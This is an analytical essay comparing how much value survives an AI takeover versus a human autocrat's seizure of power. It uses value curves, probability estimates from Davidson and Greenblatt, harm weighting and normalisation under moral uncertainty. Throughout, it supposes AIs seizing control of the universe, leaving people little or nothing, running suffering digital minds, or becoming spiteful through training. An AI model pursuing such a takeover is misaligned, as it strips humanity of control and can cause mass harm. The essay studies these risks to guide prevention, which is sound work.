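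The logarithmic column depends on how many doublings separate each future's share from the whole universe. Each doubling adds 1.4% of the value of the best feasible future. The autocrat's 5% is a little over four doublings short, a loss of 6%, and the AI's billionth is about 30 doublings short, a loss of 42%.

On the saturating curve, ten star systems are worth 0.91 and a hundred are worth 0.99. The value of the AI's two trillion is so close to the maximum that the autocrat's much larger gift adds nothing noticeable, and only the third future is worth clearly less.

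The third row assumes that the survivors can use a whole star. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which humanity survives with a good quality of life but gets only a tiny sliver of the cosmic endowment, which could be much smaller than a star system. The Earth catches about half a billionth of the Sun's light. If people kept only the Earth, and the evaluator measured resources by energy, $n$ would be about $5 \times 10^{-10}$, and the saturating value would fall from 0.5 to about the same number. Few people who believe in a low ceiling would accept that a flourishing Earth is worth so little. They need a curve that bends at the scale of a planet, which would raise the third row and leave the saturating values in the first two almost unchanged.

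### Ratios and differences

On the linear curve, the autocrat's future loses 95% of the value of the best feasible future, so AI takeover is worse by only 5% of that value. The difference sounds much larger as a ratio, because the autocrat's future is 50 million times as valuable as the AI's.

| Autocrat's 5% against AI's one billionth | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the values | 50 million | 1.6 | about 1 |
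| Difference between the values | 0.05 | 0.36 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Value lost under the autocrat | 0.95 | 0.06 | about $10^{-20}$ |
| Value lost under the AI | almost 1 | 0.42 | $5 \times 10^{-13}$ |

Of the three curves, the logarithmic one has the largest difference, about seven times that of the linear curve, so the choice of ruler matters most to the logarithmic evaluator. Comparing only ratios would wrongly suggest that it matters most to the linear evaluator, because the ratio is by far the largest on the linear curve.

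The linear ratio also depends heavily on the share the AI would leave, which is the hardest number to estimate. If the AI left one trillionth instead of one billionth, the ratio would rise to 50 billion, while the difference would stay at 0.05. If the AI left nothing, the ratio would be undefined.

The ratio does show how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to swap one future for the other. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale of gambles, a linear evaluator should prefer a 1 in 40 million chance of the autocrat's future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of the AI's future, though nobody is likely to face that choice.

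A more realistic choice is which takeover to work on preventing. Let $V_0$ be the value of the future if neither takeover happens, and $V_i$ the value if takeover $i$ does. Lowering the chance of that takeover by $\Delta p$ then gains

$$\Delta p \times (V_0 - V_i)$$

If $V_0$ is 1, a linear evaluator gains 0.01 by cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point, and 0.0095 by cutting the risk of autocracy by the same amount. The two reductions are almost equally valuable, despite the ratio of 50 million. For a logarithmic evaluator, the gains are 0.0042 and 0.0006, so cutting the risk of AI takeover is about seven times as valuable. A saturating evaluator gains almost nothing from either, and would need another reason to oppose these takeovers, such as the people killed or the suffering a ruler might cause.

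An ordinary future is probably worth less than 1, though. If $V_0$ is only 0.1, a linear evaluator gains 0.1 per unit of probability by preventing the AI takeover and 0.05 by preventing the autocracy, so preventing the takeover is now twice as valuable. Pessimism about ordinary human futures therefore strengthens the case for giving priority to preventing AI takeover.

Any doubts about how well free people would use their resources have to apply equally to the people who receive an autocrat's gifts. If an evaluator set $V_0$ to 0.03, which assumes that free people would waste most of their resources, but still assumed that the recipients would use their gifts perfectly, preventing the autocrat would seem to do harm.

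Greenblatt gives one reason an ordinary future might use most resources well even if most people don't care about doing so. Suppose people who control 10% of resources want to use vast amounts of computation for good ends, and the other 90% is controlled by people competing for status. The status seekers may prefer fancy land on Earth or the coolest-looking stars, in which case the first group can buy most of the computing resources cheaply. Under a sole ruler, people who want to use computation for good ends can't make this trade if they have no property.

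### How the probabilities enter

The expected loss from a takeover is its probability multiplied by the value lost if it happens. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% over the next 30 years, and says he would have put the chance of a coup at about 2% without AI. In an online exchange with Barnett from about 2023, Greenblatt guessed that there was a 25% chance that AIs would seize power in something like a coup or revolution.

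With the shares from the example and $V_0$ at 1, a linear evaluator would get an expected loss of 0.095 from the human coup and 0.25 from the AI takeover. A logarithmic evaluator would get 0.006 and 0.11. Both would call AI takeover the bigger risk, by a factor of about 3 for the linear evaluator and about 17 for the logarithmic one.

These totals illustrate the method and aren't meant as estimates. A coup in the United States falls far short of lasting control of everything humanity could reach. If only one in five of these coups led to that control, the linear figure for the human case would fall to 0.019. Counting coups in other countries would raise it. Davidson and Greenblatt also answered different questions, since only Davidson gave a time limit.

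The smaller risk may be the better one to work on, because effort may reduce it more easily. Suppose a programme could cut either the chance of autocracy by two percentage points or the chance of AI takeover by one, and two evaluators agree on every probability and share but value resources differently. The linear evaluator gains 0.019 from reducing the chance of autocracy and 0.01 from reducing the chance of AI takeover, so they choose to work on autocracy. The logarithmic evaluator gains 0.0012 and 0.0042 respectively, so they choose AI takeover.

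Other decisions reduce one risk but increase the other. For example, restricting advanced AI to one closely guarded project might make AI takeover less likely but give the project's leader a better chance of seizing power. If the policy adds one percentage point to the risk of autocracy, a linear evaluator should accept it only if it removes at least 0.95 points of AI takeover risk, while a logarithmic evaluator should accept it if it removes at least about 0.14 points.

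### Distributions instead of single shares

So far each ruler has had a single share, but by the earlier estimates, different kinds of autocrat and AI would leave very different shares. Suppose the autocrat has a 90% chance of leaving 0.001% and a 10% chance of leaving 50%, while the AI has a 70% chance of leaving nothing, a 25% chance of leaving one billionth and a 5% chance of leaving 50%. For each ruler, the evaluator converts each possible share into a value and then averages the values, weighted by their probabilities.

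| Expected value | Autocrat | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Logarithmic | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Saturating | about 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

On the linear curve, the autocrat's expected value is $0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 0.050009. Almost all of it comes from the 10% chance that he is generous. The AI's expected value is about 0.025, which comes from its 5% chance of leaving half the universe. Its 25% chance of leaving a billionth adds almost nothing.

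The saturating results come instead from how likely each future is to get close to the ceiling. Even the autocrat's stingy share of 0.001% contains $2 \times 10^{16}$ star systems, so his future is close to the ceiling either way. The AI's future has a 30% chance of being close to the ceiling and a 70% chance of being worth nothing.

If value is linear in resources, it therefore depends on the average share people get, which here depends on the chance of a generous ruler. If value saturates, it depends on the chance that people get at least a few star systems. The next table changes one assumption about the AI at a time.

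| Change to the AI's distribution | Linear | Saturating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a 50% share doubles, from 5% to 10%, and the chance of nothing falls to match | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Chance of nothing halves, from 70% to 35%, and the chance of one billionth rises to match | 0.025 | 0.65 |
| The small share is one star system instead of one billionth | 0.025 | 0.175 |

The first change hardly matters to a saturating evaluator, but the second more than doubles the AI's value for them. For a linear evaluator, the first change makes the AI as good as the autocrat and the second makes no visible difference, so a linear evaluator who could study only one thing should find out how likely each ruler is to be generous. Some readers of Forethought's drafts expected dictators to have a good chance of coming to want what is good. If they are right, 10% is too low a chance of a generous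 autocrat.

If value levels off early, who rules can matter less or more, depending on the distributions of shares. In the first example, saturation almost completely closed a gap of 0.05. With these distributions, it widens the gap from 0.025 to 0.7, because when value levels off early, even a small share is worth far more than nothing, although large shares are all worth about the same.

The calculation also has to convert each possible share into value before averaging. The AI's average share is 2.5%, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ star systems. Putting that average into the saturating curve gives a value of about 1 instead of the correct 0.3, and putting it into the logarithmic curve gives 0.92 instead of 0.19. This mistake always favours the ruler, because on a curve that flattens, the value of the average share is at least as high as the average value. The order makes no difference only on the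 linear curve.

A single probability can stand in for the whole distribution when the possible futures are dichotomous, meaning either extremely good or comparatively worthless. Forethought argues that if likely futures were dichotomous, reducing existential risk could be the only priority. It considers a ceiling on value as one possible reason to think they are, but doesn't find that reason adequate. In this example, the AI's possible futures do look dichotomous to a saturating evaluator, who needs to know only the 30% chance of getting something. They don't look dichotomous to a logarithmic evaluator, who values them at 0, 0.58 and 0.99. The autocrat's futures aren't dichotomous even for the saturating evaluator, because they are all close to the maximum value.

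Greenblatt's published guesses about survival can replace some of the invented numbers. His 25% chance of extinction in the Redwood Research notes implies a 75% chance that some people survive. If survivors always kept one star system and used it well, the saturating value of an AI takeover would be about 0.38. Greenblatt's reader, who gave at most a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even slightly about people, would get at most 0.05 to 0.075. A linear evaluator would put both values at essentially zero.

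Greenblatt also thinks that, on typical worldviews, whether extinction after an AI takeover is 10% or 90% likely shouldn't change people's actions much. This depends partly on which value curve they use. On the linear curve, he is right if the survivors would get only a tiny share. On the saturating curve, going from 10% to 90% would lower the value of an AI takeover from 0.45 to 0.05, a larger change than most disagreements about autocrats produce.

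Survival might also matter because a ruler could later lose control. In the comments on Davidson's note, Barnett suggested that a large population kept alive but powerless by a tyrant like Hitler wouldn't be very different ethically from extinction. The commenter he was arguing with thought the two were extremely different, because living people might still get a better world. If value is linear in resources, the commenter is partly right. If the inhabitants of one spared star system had a one-in-a-million chance of someday regaining the whole universe, that chance would be worth $10^{-6}$, or about two quadrillion times as much as the star system itself. But this is still tiny compared with 0.025, so the chance of a generous ruler would matter far more.

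### Reading published estimates

Published guesses about how much value a takeover would preserve often can't be used directly in a comparison, because each is a percentage of something different and assumes a particular value curve.

In the same exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control. He guessed 50–90% for aliens, and would have been happier to hand the universe to them than to the AIs.

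His baseline is a fairly ordinary kind of human control, neither the best feasible future nor an autocracy. He had in mind something like today's Western institutions and AI companies, with people keeping control, using AI for a great deal of research and then deciding what to do with the universe. If this baseline is worth 0.5, his figures mean that an AI takeover is worth 0.05 to 0.15. His 10–30% is a fraction of the baseline's value, while the 5% for the autocrat in the first example is a fraction of the best feasible future, so comparing the percentages directly would wrongly suggest that the AI is two to six times better.

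Greenblatt's views imply a curve that is close to linear. He said he cares about how the far future uses its resources overall, and that extinction wouldn't be much worse than a complete AI takeover that people survived. Someone who thinks value levels off at a small share of resources could hardly say that, because their curve would put the value near 1 if an AI used even a tenth of the universe well.

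The 10–30% also seems to be an average over very different possibilities. Greenblatt wrote elsewhere that even if two parties are both trying to create good experiences, one could produce 100 times less good per unit of computation by the other's standards. A hundredfold shortfall would leave 1% of the value, well below his range. But if there's a 20% chance that the AI's values match his almost perfectly and an 80% chance of the hundredfold shortfall, the average is about 21%. A linear evaluator can use that average directly, but anyone with a different curve needs the full distribution.

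He didn't claim much precision. He had spent about one working day on the question, and he thought the people whose judgement he would trust had probably spent less than three person-years on it in total.

Barnett answered with figures of his own, expressed as percentages of the value of aligned AI built the next day:

| | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Built tomorrow | 100% | 15% |
| Built in 100 years | 50% | 25% |

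The 15% falls within Greenblatt's range, but it comes from a very different view of value. A century's delay puts only about 300 galaxies out of reach, or 1.5 parts in 100 million, so someone who values resources linearly would give aligned AI in 100 years almost exactly 100%. Greenblatt asked why the figure dropped so far. Barnett explained that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, their present values, and sentient life having good experiences, and much of that will be gone in a century.

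No curve that depends only on resources can reproduce Barnett's table, because half the value disappears during a delay that loses almost no resources. The loss from misalignment also depends on the date. Unaligned AI loses 85% of the available value if it comes tomorrow, but only half if it comes in 100 years, when less of what Barnett cares about is left to lose.

The difference has large practical consequences. By Barnett's figures, building AI tomorrow beats waiting a century for certainly aligned AI if the chance of misalignment is below about 59%. A linear evaluator who thinks an AI takeover keeps 20% of the value should wait if that chance is above about two in 100 million, assuming nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers, so the 59% deserves little weight. But two people who both say that unaligned AI keeps "about 15–20%"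 can mean very different things.

Greenblatt thought the underlying disagreement in such cases is more about diminishing returns than about whether future people count. Someone who cared only about people now alive, but valued resources linearly, would want to fill the universe with happy copies of those people, which hardly anyone wants. People usually want to satisfy the preferences of everyone now living, which takes a tiny part of the available resources.

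Estimates for human power grabs are harder to interpret. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* compares futures by how soon very advanced AI arrives. It estimates that the future is about 30–50% more valuable on medium timelines than on short ones, and 55–90% more valuable than on long ones. The first gap is mainly due to a greater risk of extreme power concentration on short timelines, and the second is mainly due to the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

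These percentages describe whole timelines, including those where nobody seizes power, so 30–50% isn't the loss under an autocrat, though it does limit what that loss could be. If medium timelines are 30–50% better than short ones, short ones are worth 23–33% less than medium ones. If power concentration explains the whole gap and never happens on medium timelines, its probability on short timelines multiplied by the fraction of value it destroys must equal 23–33%. If it sometimes happens on medium timelines too, that product must be higher.

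For a linear evaluator and an autocrat who leaves others 5%, this requires a probability of autocracy of at least 24–35%, which is high but possible. A logarithmic evaluator loses only 6% under the same autocrat, so even certain autocracy couldn't produce the gap. On the saturating curve, rulers would have to leave others almost nothing in roughly a quarter of cases or more. The published figures therefore fit either a roughly linear curve or a very pessimistic view of autocrats. These limits are rough because power concentration is the main cause of the gap but not the only one.

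Davidson's note from January 2025 gives no percentage. He leans towards AI takeover being less bad in terms of how well each ruler would use the cosmic endowment "in expectation", which suggests a linear curve. On that curve, only the average matters, so the greater uncertainty he sees in AI values doesn't by itself make AI takeover worse. On a saturating curve, that uncertainty counts heavily against the AI if it includes a substantial chance that people get nothing. A reader who assumes a saturating curve could therefore accept everything Davidson expects about the two rulers' values and still conclude that AI takeover is worse.

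Davidson's later ranking of human coups is also easier to justify on some curves than on others. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he says that ten people seizing power would be better than one, though still very bad, because a group has more moral views, more room for compromise and weaker selection for psychopaths. As an earlier example showed, splitting power among ten people needn't raise the average share, but it raises the chance that at least one of them is generous. A saturating evaluator therefore gains from the split itself, while a linear evaluator gains only if the ten make better decisions together or have better characters, as Davidson expects.

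## Counting resources used to cause harm

The comparison so far assumes that a ruler's resources go either to ends that other people value or to ends worth nothing. Some could also go to things worse than nothing, such as torture or a workforce of miserable digital minds. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, call outcomes with severe suffering on an astronomical scale "suffering risks". Let the harmful share, $h$, be the fraction of the reachable universe that a ruler uses in ways the evaluator considers bad. It's separate from the valued share, $s$, so both can be larger under one ruler than under another.

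### Harm on the linear curve

If value is linear, harm simply subtracts from it:

$$V = s - wh$$

Here $w$ is how many units of resources must be used well to offset one unit used harmfully. If $w$ is 1, an autocrat with a 5% valued share and a 1% harmful share leaves a future worth 0.04. If $w$ is 10, the same future is worth $0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$, which is worse than extinction even though the valued share is five times the harmful share. With the valued share held at 5%, the future's value falls to zero when the harmful share reaches 5% if $w$ is 1, or 0.5% if $w$ is 10.

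The weight $w$ depends on a moral judgement about how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering, and on the factual question of how much of each the same resources can produce. Forethought notes that some bad things may take far fewer resources to create than the good things that would compensate for them. If a computer could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, $w$ would be 10 even for someone who weighs pain and pleasure equally. $w$ could be well below 1 for unintended suffering, because nobody is trying to make it as intense as possible.

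Small-scale cruelty barely affects a linear evaluator's estimate. If the autocrat turned one whole galaxy into a prison, the loss with $w$ at 10 would be 5 parts in 10 billion. For the prison to cancel his 5% valued share, $w$ would have to be a billion.

### Joint and separate counting

If value has a ceiling, the evaluator also has to decide when to subtract the harm. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve to what is left. Separate counting applies the curve to each total and then subtracts one result from the other. With the saturating curve used earlier, $f(n) = n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is a number of star systems, and with $g$ star systems' worth of goods and $b$ of bads, the two methods are:

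$$\text{joint: } f(g - b) \qquad \text{separate: } f(g) - f(b)$$

Both formulas assume for now that the limits on harm and good are equal in size. If there are more bads than goods, the joint value is $-f(b - g)$.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with another that has 5 units of good and no bad. If each unit is a star system's worth, the results are:

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
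|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate | 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | 0.83 |

The larger, mixed future is better than the smaller, clean one under joint counting, but worse under separate counting. Under joint counting, the unit of bad only cancels the tenth unit of good, which was worth less than 0.01. Under separate counting, the same unit counts as the first unit of bad, so it falls on the steepest part of the curve and reduces the total value by 0.5.

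Moorhouse and MacAskill think separate counting is the more natural method, but it makes a good future extremely hard to achieve. They imagine a civilisation that has spread to all $10^{22}$ stars they count as within reach and uses one star system's worth of resources for bad things. Suppose an evaluator thinks common-sense utopia, which also occupies one star system, is more than halfway to the ceiling, and treats goods and bads symmetrically. One star system of bads must then be more than halfway to the floor, so the whole civilisation is worth less than 0.5, Moorhouse and MacAskill's cutoff for a "mostly-great" future. For example, if common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, the civilisation is worth 0.2.

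With the $2 \times 10^{21}$ stars assumed in the earlier tables, the same star system is 5 parts in $10^{22}$. It's hard to imagine any large society keeping harm that low. The world's wealth today is about $400 trillion, and one part in $10^{22}$ of that is four millionths of a cent.

### Objections to each method

The main objection to joint counting is that a tiny difference can greatly change the future's value. Suppose a million galaxies of flourishing exactly cancel a million galaxies of suffering, so the future is no better or worse than extinction. Adding one flourishing star system raises the future's value to 0.5, and adding nine more raises it to 0.91. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could turn a worthless future into a nearly ideal one.

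That example needs an almost exact balance, which is unlikely, but joint counting also has a problem in ordinary cases. If an autocrat leaves 5% of resources to good ends and uses 1% for harm, with $w$ at 1, the net 4% is so far up the curve that the future is worth almost exactly 1. The suffering in 200 million galaxies barely lowers its value. But if $w$ rises above 5, the same future is worth almost −1. An evaluator who is unsure whether $w$ is 4 or 6 therefore can't say whether this is one of the best possible futures or one of the worst.

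The floor on harm creates problems for both methods. Suppose a world with 100 star systems of suffering and nothing good has a value of −0.99. Under separate counting, adding a trillion more star systems of suffering and one flourishing system raises the value to about −0.5. Under joint counting, the evaluator should accept a gamble with a 50% chance of adding the trillion systems of suffering and a 50% chance of adding just enough good to cancel the original 100, because its expected value is also about −0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that any floor reached at a small enough scale to matter is implausible.

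A floor closer to zero than the ceiling would be worse still. Under separate counting, any future with enough of both goods and bads would then have positive value, no matter how much more suffering than happiness it contained.

If good has a ceiling but bad has no floor, each extra star system of suffering is as bad as the last. Counting the two separately then implies that slightly more than one star system of suffering outweighs any amount of flourishing. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may be the least implausible kind of view with a ceiling, though it requires a future almost free of harm. Forethought points out that, on this view, past atrocities also permanently lower the value of the best future still available, because later good can't fully make up for them. A higher ceiling would let good outweigh more harm, but would lose the intuitive appeal of a low one.

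Removing the floor can also make extinction look attractive, whichever way the evaluator counts. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, so a chance of about one in 10,000 of that future is enough to cancel an otherwise certain best feasible future. They mention that an evaluator could avoid preferring extinction by believing that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't, and would be more likely than we would to make it terrible.

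### Sadism, revenge and spite

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien aims would have no such motives, and developers will try to avoid rewarding cruelty in training. One commenter on Davidson's note listed many other reasons people hurt each other, including religious dogma, envy, ideas about justice and the wish to keep others in their place. An AI might have none of these, and making people suffer doesn't help achieve most goals.

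How much harm this would do depends on whether the ruler's cruel desires can be satisfied. Revenge on living enemies needs few resources, and a sadist who wants to watch his victims can't use distant galaxies. In both cases, the share of resources used to cause harm would be small. A belief that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment is more dangerous, because a ruler who could simulate people might never finish punishing them. As with shrines, a weak but steady desire for punishment could take up galaxies he had no other use for.

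*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) reports that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, but a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. It also mentions belief systems that condemn sinners to eternal torment. Retribution may therefore be a bigger danger than sadism under an average autocrat, though the people who seize power could be unusually sadistic.

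Macé and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that AIs would be free of such motives. They define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Training could produce it in four ways:

- Spite can be useful in bargaining. Opponents may give in to an agent that they expect to fight even when fighting is costly.
- Training might select whichever agent scores highest in a group. An agent can then succeed by lowering the others' scores, and may come to value doing so.
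- An AI that learns by imitating people may copy their habit of retaliating when it gains them nothing.
- A harmless or useful tendency may generalise badly. For example, agents may learn to cooperate under the threat of endless punishment. If they always cooperate, nobody ever carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity.

These routes are theoretical, partly based on analogies with human evolution, and don't show how likely a spiteful AI is. A little evidence suggests that training can produce nasty behaviour by accident. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes a paper from the Anthropic Fellows programme, which found that language models' personas can unexpectedly develop traits such as "evil". But a persona that says cruel things might have no lasting wish to hurt anyone.

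Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their own performance rather than their rank, replacing zero-sum games, and filtering vengeful examples out of training data. They aren't confident these changes would work on an AI that ends up misaligned anyway. The changes could also backfire, because rivals may offer worse terms to an AI they don't expect to retaliate, though Macé and colleagues think this effect would be fairly small.

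Davidson's argument is strongest for an AI that is indifferent to people. An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way might keep huge numbers of them in conditions they hate. In the comments on Davidson's note, one person expected the most alien values to lead to extinction and thought partial alignment could be worse. Another, who expected an AI's goals to be nearly random, thought goals exactly opposite to ours were about as likely as goals that matched them. Training an AI to represent human wants in detail may therefore raise both the chance that a large share of resources is used for things we value and the chance that a large share is used to cause harm.

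### Threats and suffering as a by-product

Threats can cause suffering that neither side wants. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals, and she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If Bob gives in, he has fewer resources left for what he values, so a threat can lower the valued share even if nobody carries it out. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the animals suffer. MacAskill wrote in his summary for Forethought that threats may be hard to prevent, and that if nobody prevents them, the future could even end up "worse than nothing".

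A sole ruler faces fewer threats than a world of many powers, because nobody under their rule has the means to make them. Threats could still come from rivals during the struggle for control, or from distant civilisations. Davidson expects an AI to handle threats better than a human because it would be more competent, though he says a human who followed AI advice could do just as well.

An AI that doesn't care what happens to people also has some protection from threats, since nobody gains anything by threatening to torture people to influence it. Macé and colleagues similarly expect wars between AIs to destroy much of the future's value only if at least one side is acting to some extent on human preferences. An AI with better values might therefore leave more to others but also give its enemies a reason to cause suffering.

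Digital minds could also suffer as a by-product of their work. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people may treat digital beings like any other software, which owners can use as they wish. A selfish autocrat might run digital servants whose lives are bad, and an AI might run suffering minds to manage its factories. Neither would need to be cruel, and the suffering could go unnoticed because whoever trained these minds could train them to say they were content.

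By-product suffering could reach a far larger scale than sadism because it grows with the ruler's activity. If a ruler builds everywhere and 1% of what they build runs minds that suffer, then 1% of all resources cause harm. Some evaluators would count a larger share as harmful. On critical-level views, which count a life as good only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, a universe of happy but very short-lived workers could have negative value. But the autocrat would probably use AI workers too, and if both rulers run the same number of suffering minds, the harm cancels in the linear comparison.

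### How much harm reverses the ranking

Suppose the autocrat leaves 5% of resources to ends that others value, while an indifferent AI leaves nothing to those ends and causes no harm. If $w = 1$, a linear evaluator ranks the autocrat's future below the AI's once he uses more than 5% of resources to cause harm. At 6%, his future is worth −0.01 and the AI's is worth 0.

The table gives this threshold for each curve, and for a second AI that also causes no harm but leaves one star system to people, who use it well. All rows except the last use the same curve for harm and good.

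| | AI leaves nothing | AI spares one star system |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic or saturating, joint | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic, separate | 5% | 2.5% |
| Saturating, separate | 5% | 5 parts in $10^{22}$ |
| Saturating, separate, no floor on harm | 5 parts in $10^{22}$ | 2.5 parts in $10^{22}$ |

If harm weighs ten times as much, every threshold falls to a tenth of its value. The first column is mostly 5% because an AI future worth exactly zero beats the autocrat's only if his is worse than extinction. When the AI spares one star system, a saturating evaluator who counts separately values the AI's future at 0.5. The autocrat's future starts near 1, and one star system of suffering lowers it to 0.5.

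If the AI also causes harm, the autocrat has to cause more to rank below it. Suppose the AI that leaves nothing runs suffering minds on 1% of the universe. With $w$ at 1, the linear threshold rises from 5% to 6%. On the saturating curve with separate counting and a floor, the AI's future is worth close to −1, while an autocrat who leaves 5% can't do worse than about 0 and so can't rank below the AI.

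The odds of each kind of autocrat also matter, since nobody knows which kind would take over. Suppose every autocrat leaves 5%, but one in 20 also spends half the universe on punishment. The average harmful share is 2.5%, so the linear value is 0.025 if $w$ is 1 and −0.2 if $w$ is 10. A saturating evaluator who counts separately, with a floor, puts the value at about 0.95, because 19 of the 20 autocrats do no harm. If instead every autocrat kept one star system as a prison, the linear value would stay at practically 0.05, but the saturating value would drop to 0.5.

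Even a generous ruler who never hurts anyone could rank below the AI on this curve, because the people who receive his 5% will probably cause some suffering. If they use one part in a billion of what they own for bad things, they use 100 billion star systems that way, and the value of the future falls almost to zero. The people in the AI's single star system could be just as flawed, but using one billionth of one star system for bad things barely lowers the value of their future, which is still about 0.5.

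## Deciding when unsure which value curve is right

Many people find both the linear and the saturating curve plausible, but neither convincing enough to rely on alone. They could treat this like any other uncertainty and weight a future's value on each curve by their credence in that curve (how likely they think it is to be right), then add the results. This is difficult because the curves have no common unit.

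### Why averaging needs a common scale

A value curve determines only how differences in value compare with each other. Multiplying every value on the linear curve by 1,000 changes none of a linear evaluator's choices, just as measuring in millimetres instead of metres doesn't change which of two tables is longer. But the same multiplication greatly changes an average of that curve and another one.

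*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares a population of four people with an average wellbeing of 50 to one of 16 people with an average of 25. Total wellbeing is 200 in the first and 400 in the second. Someone who gives equal credence to judging populations by average and by total wellbeing gets an expected value of 125 for the small population and 212.5 for the large one. If they instead write the averages as 50 million and 25 million and leave the totals unchanged, which is just as legitimate, the small population has a far higher expected value.

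No choice of unit is neutral. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider matching the total and average views at worlds with one person. The total view then determines the answer to almost every practical question, because real populations are in the billions. If the two views are matched at worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average view determines almost every answer. In both cases, the dominant view can be one the person deciding thinks is unlikely.

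### Three views with equal credence

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with someone who divides their credence equally among three views. One is linear. The other two have the same low ceiling on value, but only one has a floor.

| | Linear | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
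| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is

$$\frac{0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8}{3} \approx 0.533$$

The collected edition from Forethought prints this figure, but its next sentence equates the utopia's value with that of a 54% chance of the best feasible future. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 0.533 rounds to 53%, and an average of 0.54 would require values of about 0.81 instead of 0.8. It looks like a mistake, and nothing else in the argument depends on it. The 0.0001 stands in for a much smaller number, but replacing it with 5 parts in $10^{22}$ would leave the average at 0.533.

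How the person counts the views matters more. Two of the three views have a ceiling, so giving each view equal credence puts two-thirds of the total on views with a ceiling. Someone who gave half their credence to linear value and a quarter to each of the others would get 0.40.

### Three ways to set the scale

The 0.533 also assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this choice entirely arbitrary and test it on two options. A safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia (a future close to the best feasible one) and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

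If extinction is fixed at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, with eutopia counted as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the safety-focused option has an average value of 0.53. The upside-focused option averages about −333, almost entirely because of the view with no floor.

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this method depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Imagine someone at the time who had equal credence in the linear and saturating curves and believed the Milky Way's 100 billion stars were all there was. They must choose between a guaranteed 1,000 flourishing star systems and a gamble with a 99% chance of 2 billion and a 1% chance of extinction. The gamble is better by 0.02 on the linear curve and worse by 0.009 on the saturating one, so they prefer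 the gamble. Then they learn about the other galaxies. Neither option affects those galaxies, but the gamble's advantage on the linear curve falls to about one part in a trillion, so they switch to the guarantee.

Fixing both ends also ignores how a view spreads its values in between. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly criticize matching the best and worst options on every view. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident that lying is always wrong. The method makes one lie as bad as ten billion lives of agony, so she must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family. It gives too much influence to views that sort nearly everything into two groups. The saturating curve is such a view, because it puts most of the futures in the comparison of rulers close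 to either 0 or 1.

Equalising variance is meant to correct this. The evaluator takes a fixed range of possible futures, measures the variance of each curve's values across it, and rescales the curves so that their variances are equal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer this to the other statistical methods because they think it comes closest to giving "equal say" to views held with equal credence.

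The result depends heavily on the range of futures. Suppose people get nothing in half of the futures, half the reachable universe in 1% of them, and a billionth of it in the rest. The standard deviation is 0.5 on the saturating curve and 0.05 on the linear one, so the linear values have to be multiplied by 10 to match. If people get half the universe in only one future in a million, the multiplier is 1,000.

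Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would use the probabilities a person had before learning anything about the world. They accept that this method is hard to apply because nobody could write those probabilities down. Using only the options in the decision at hand would be easier, but it can lead someone to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. After equalising variance, Moorhouse and MacAskill find their two options almost equally good, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

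They also try comparing views pair by pair. On both the linear view and the view with no floor, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so they suggest that these views agree about how bad suffering is. In their example, this means multiplying the linear values by 10,000. The two views with a ceiling already agree about every choice among futures better than extinction, so their scales don't change. The safety-focused option is then worth 167 and the upside-focused one 1,667, which reverses the first method's ranking.

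A direct comparison of the linear and saturating curves could give a much larger multiplier. An evaluator might think that a small flourishing village is equally good whichever curve is right. The saturating curve is almost straight for resources well below one star system, so making the two curves agree there means multiplying the linear values by $2 \times 10^{21}$, the number of star systems within reach. Greaves and Ord call comparisons that rely on this kind of agreement "content-based".

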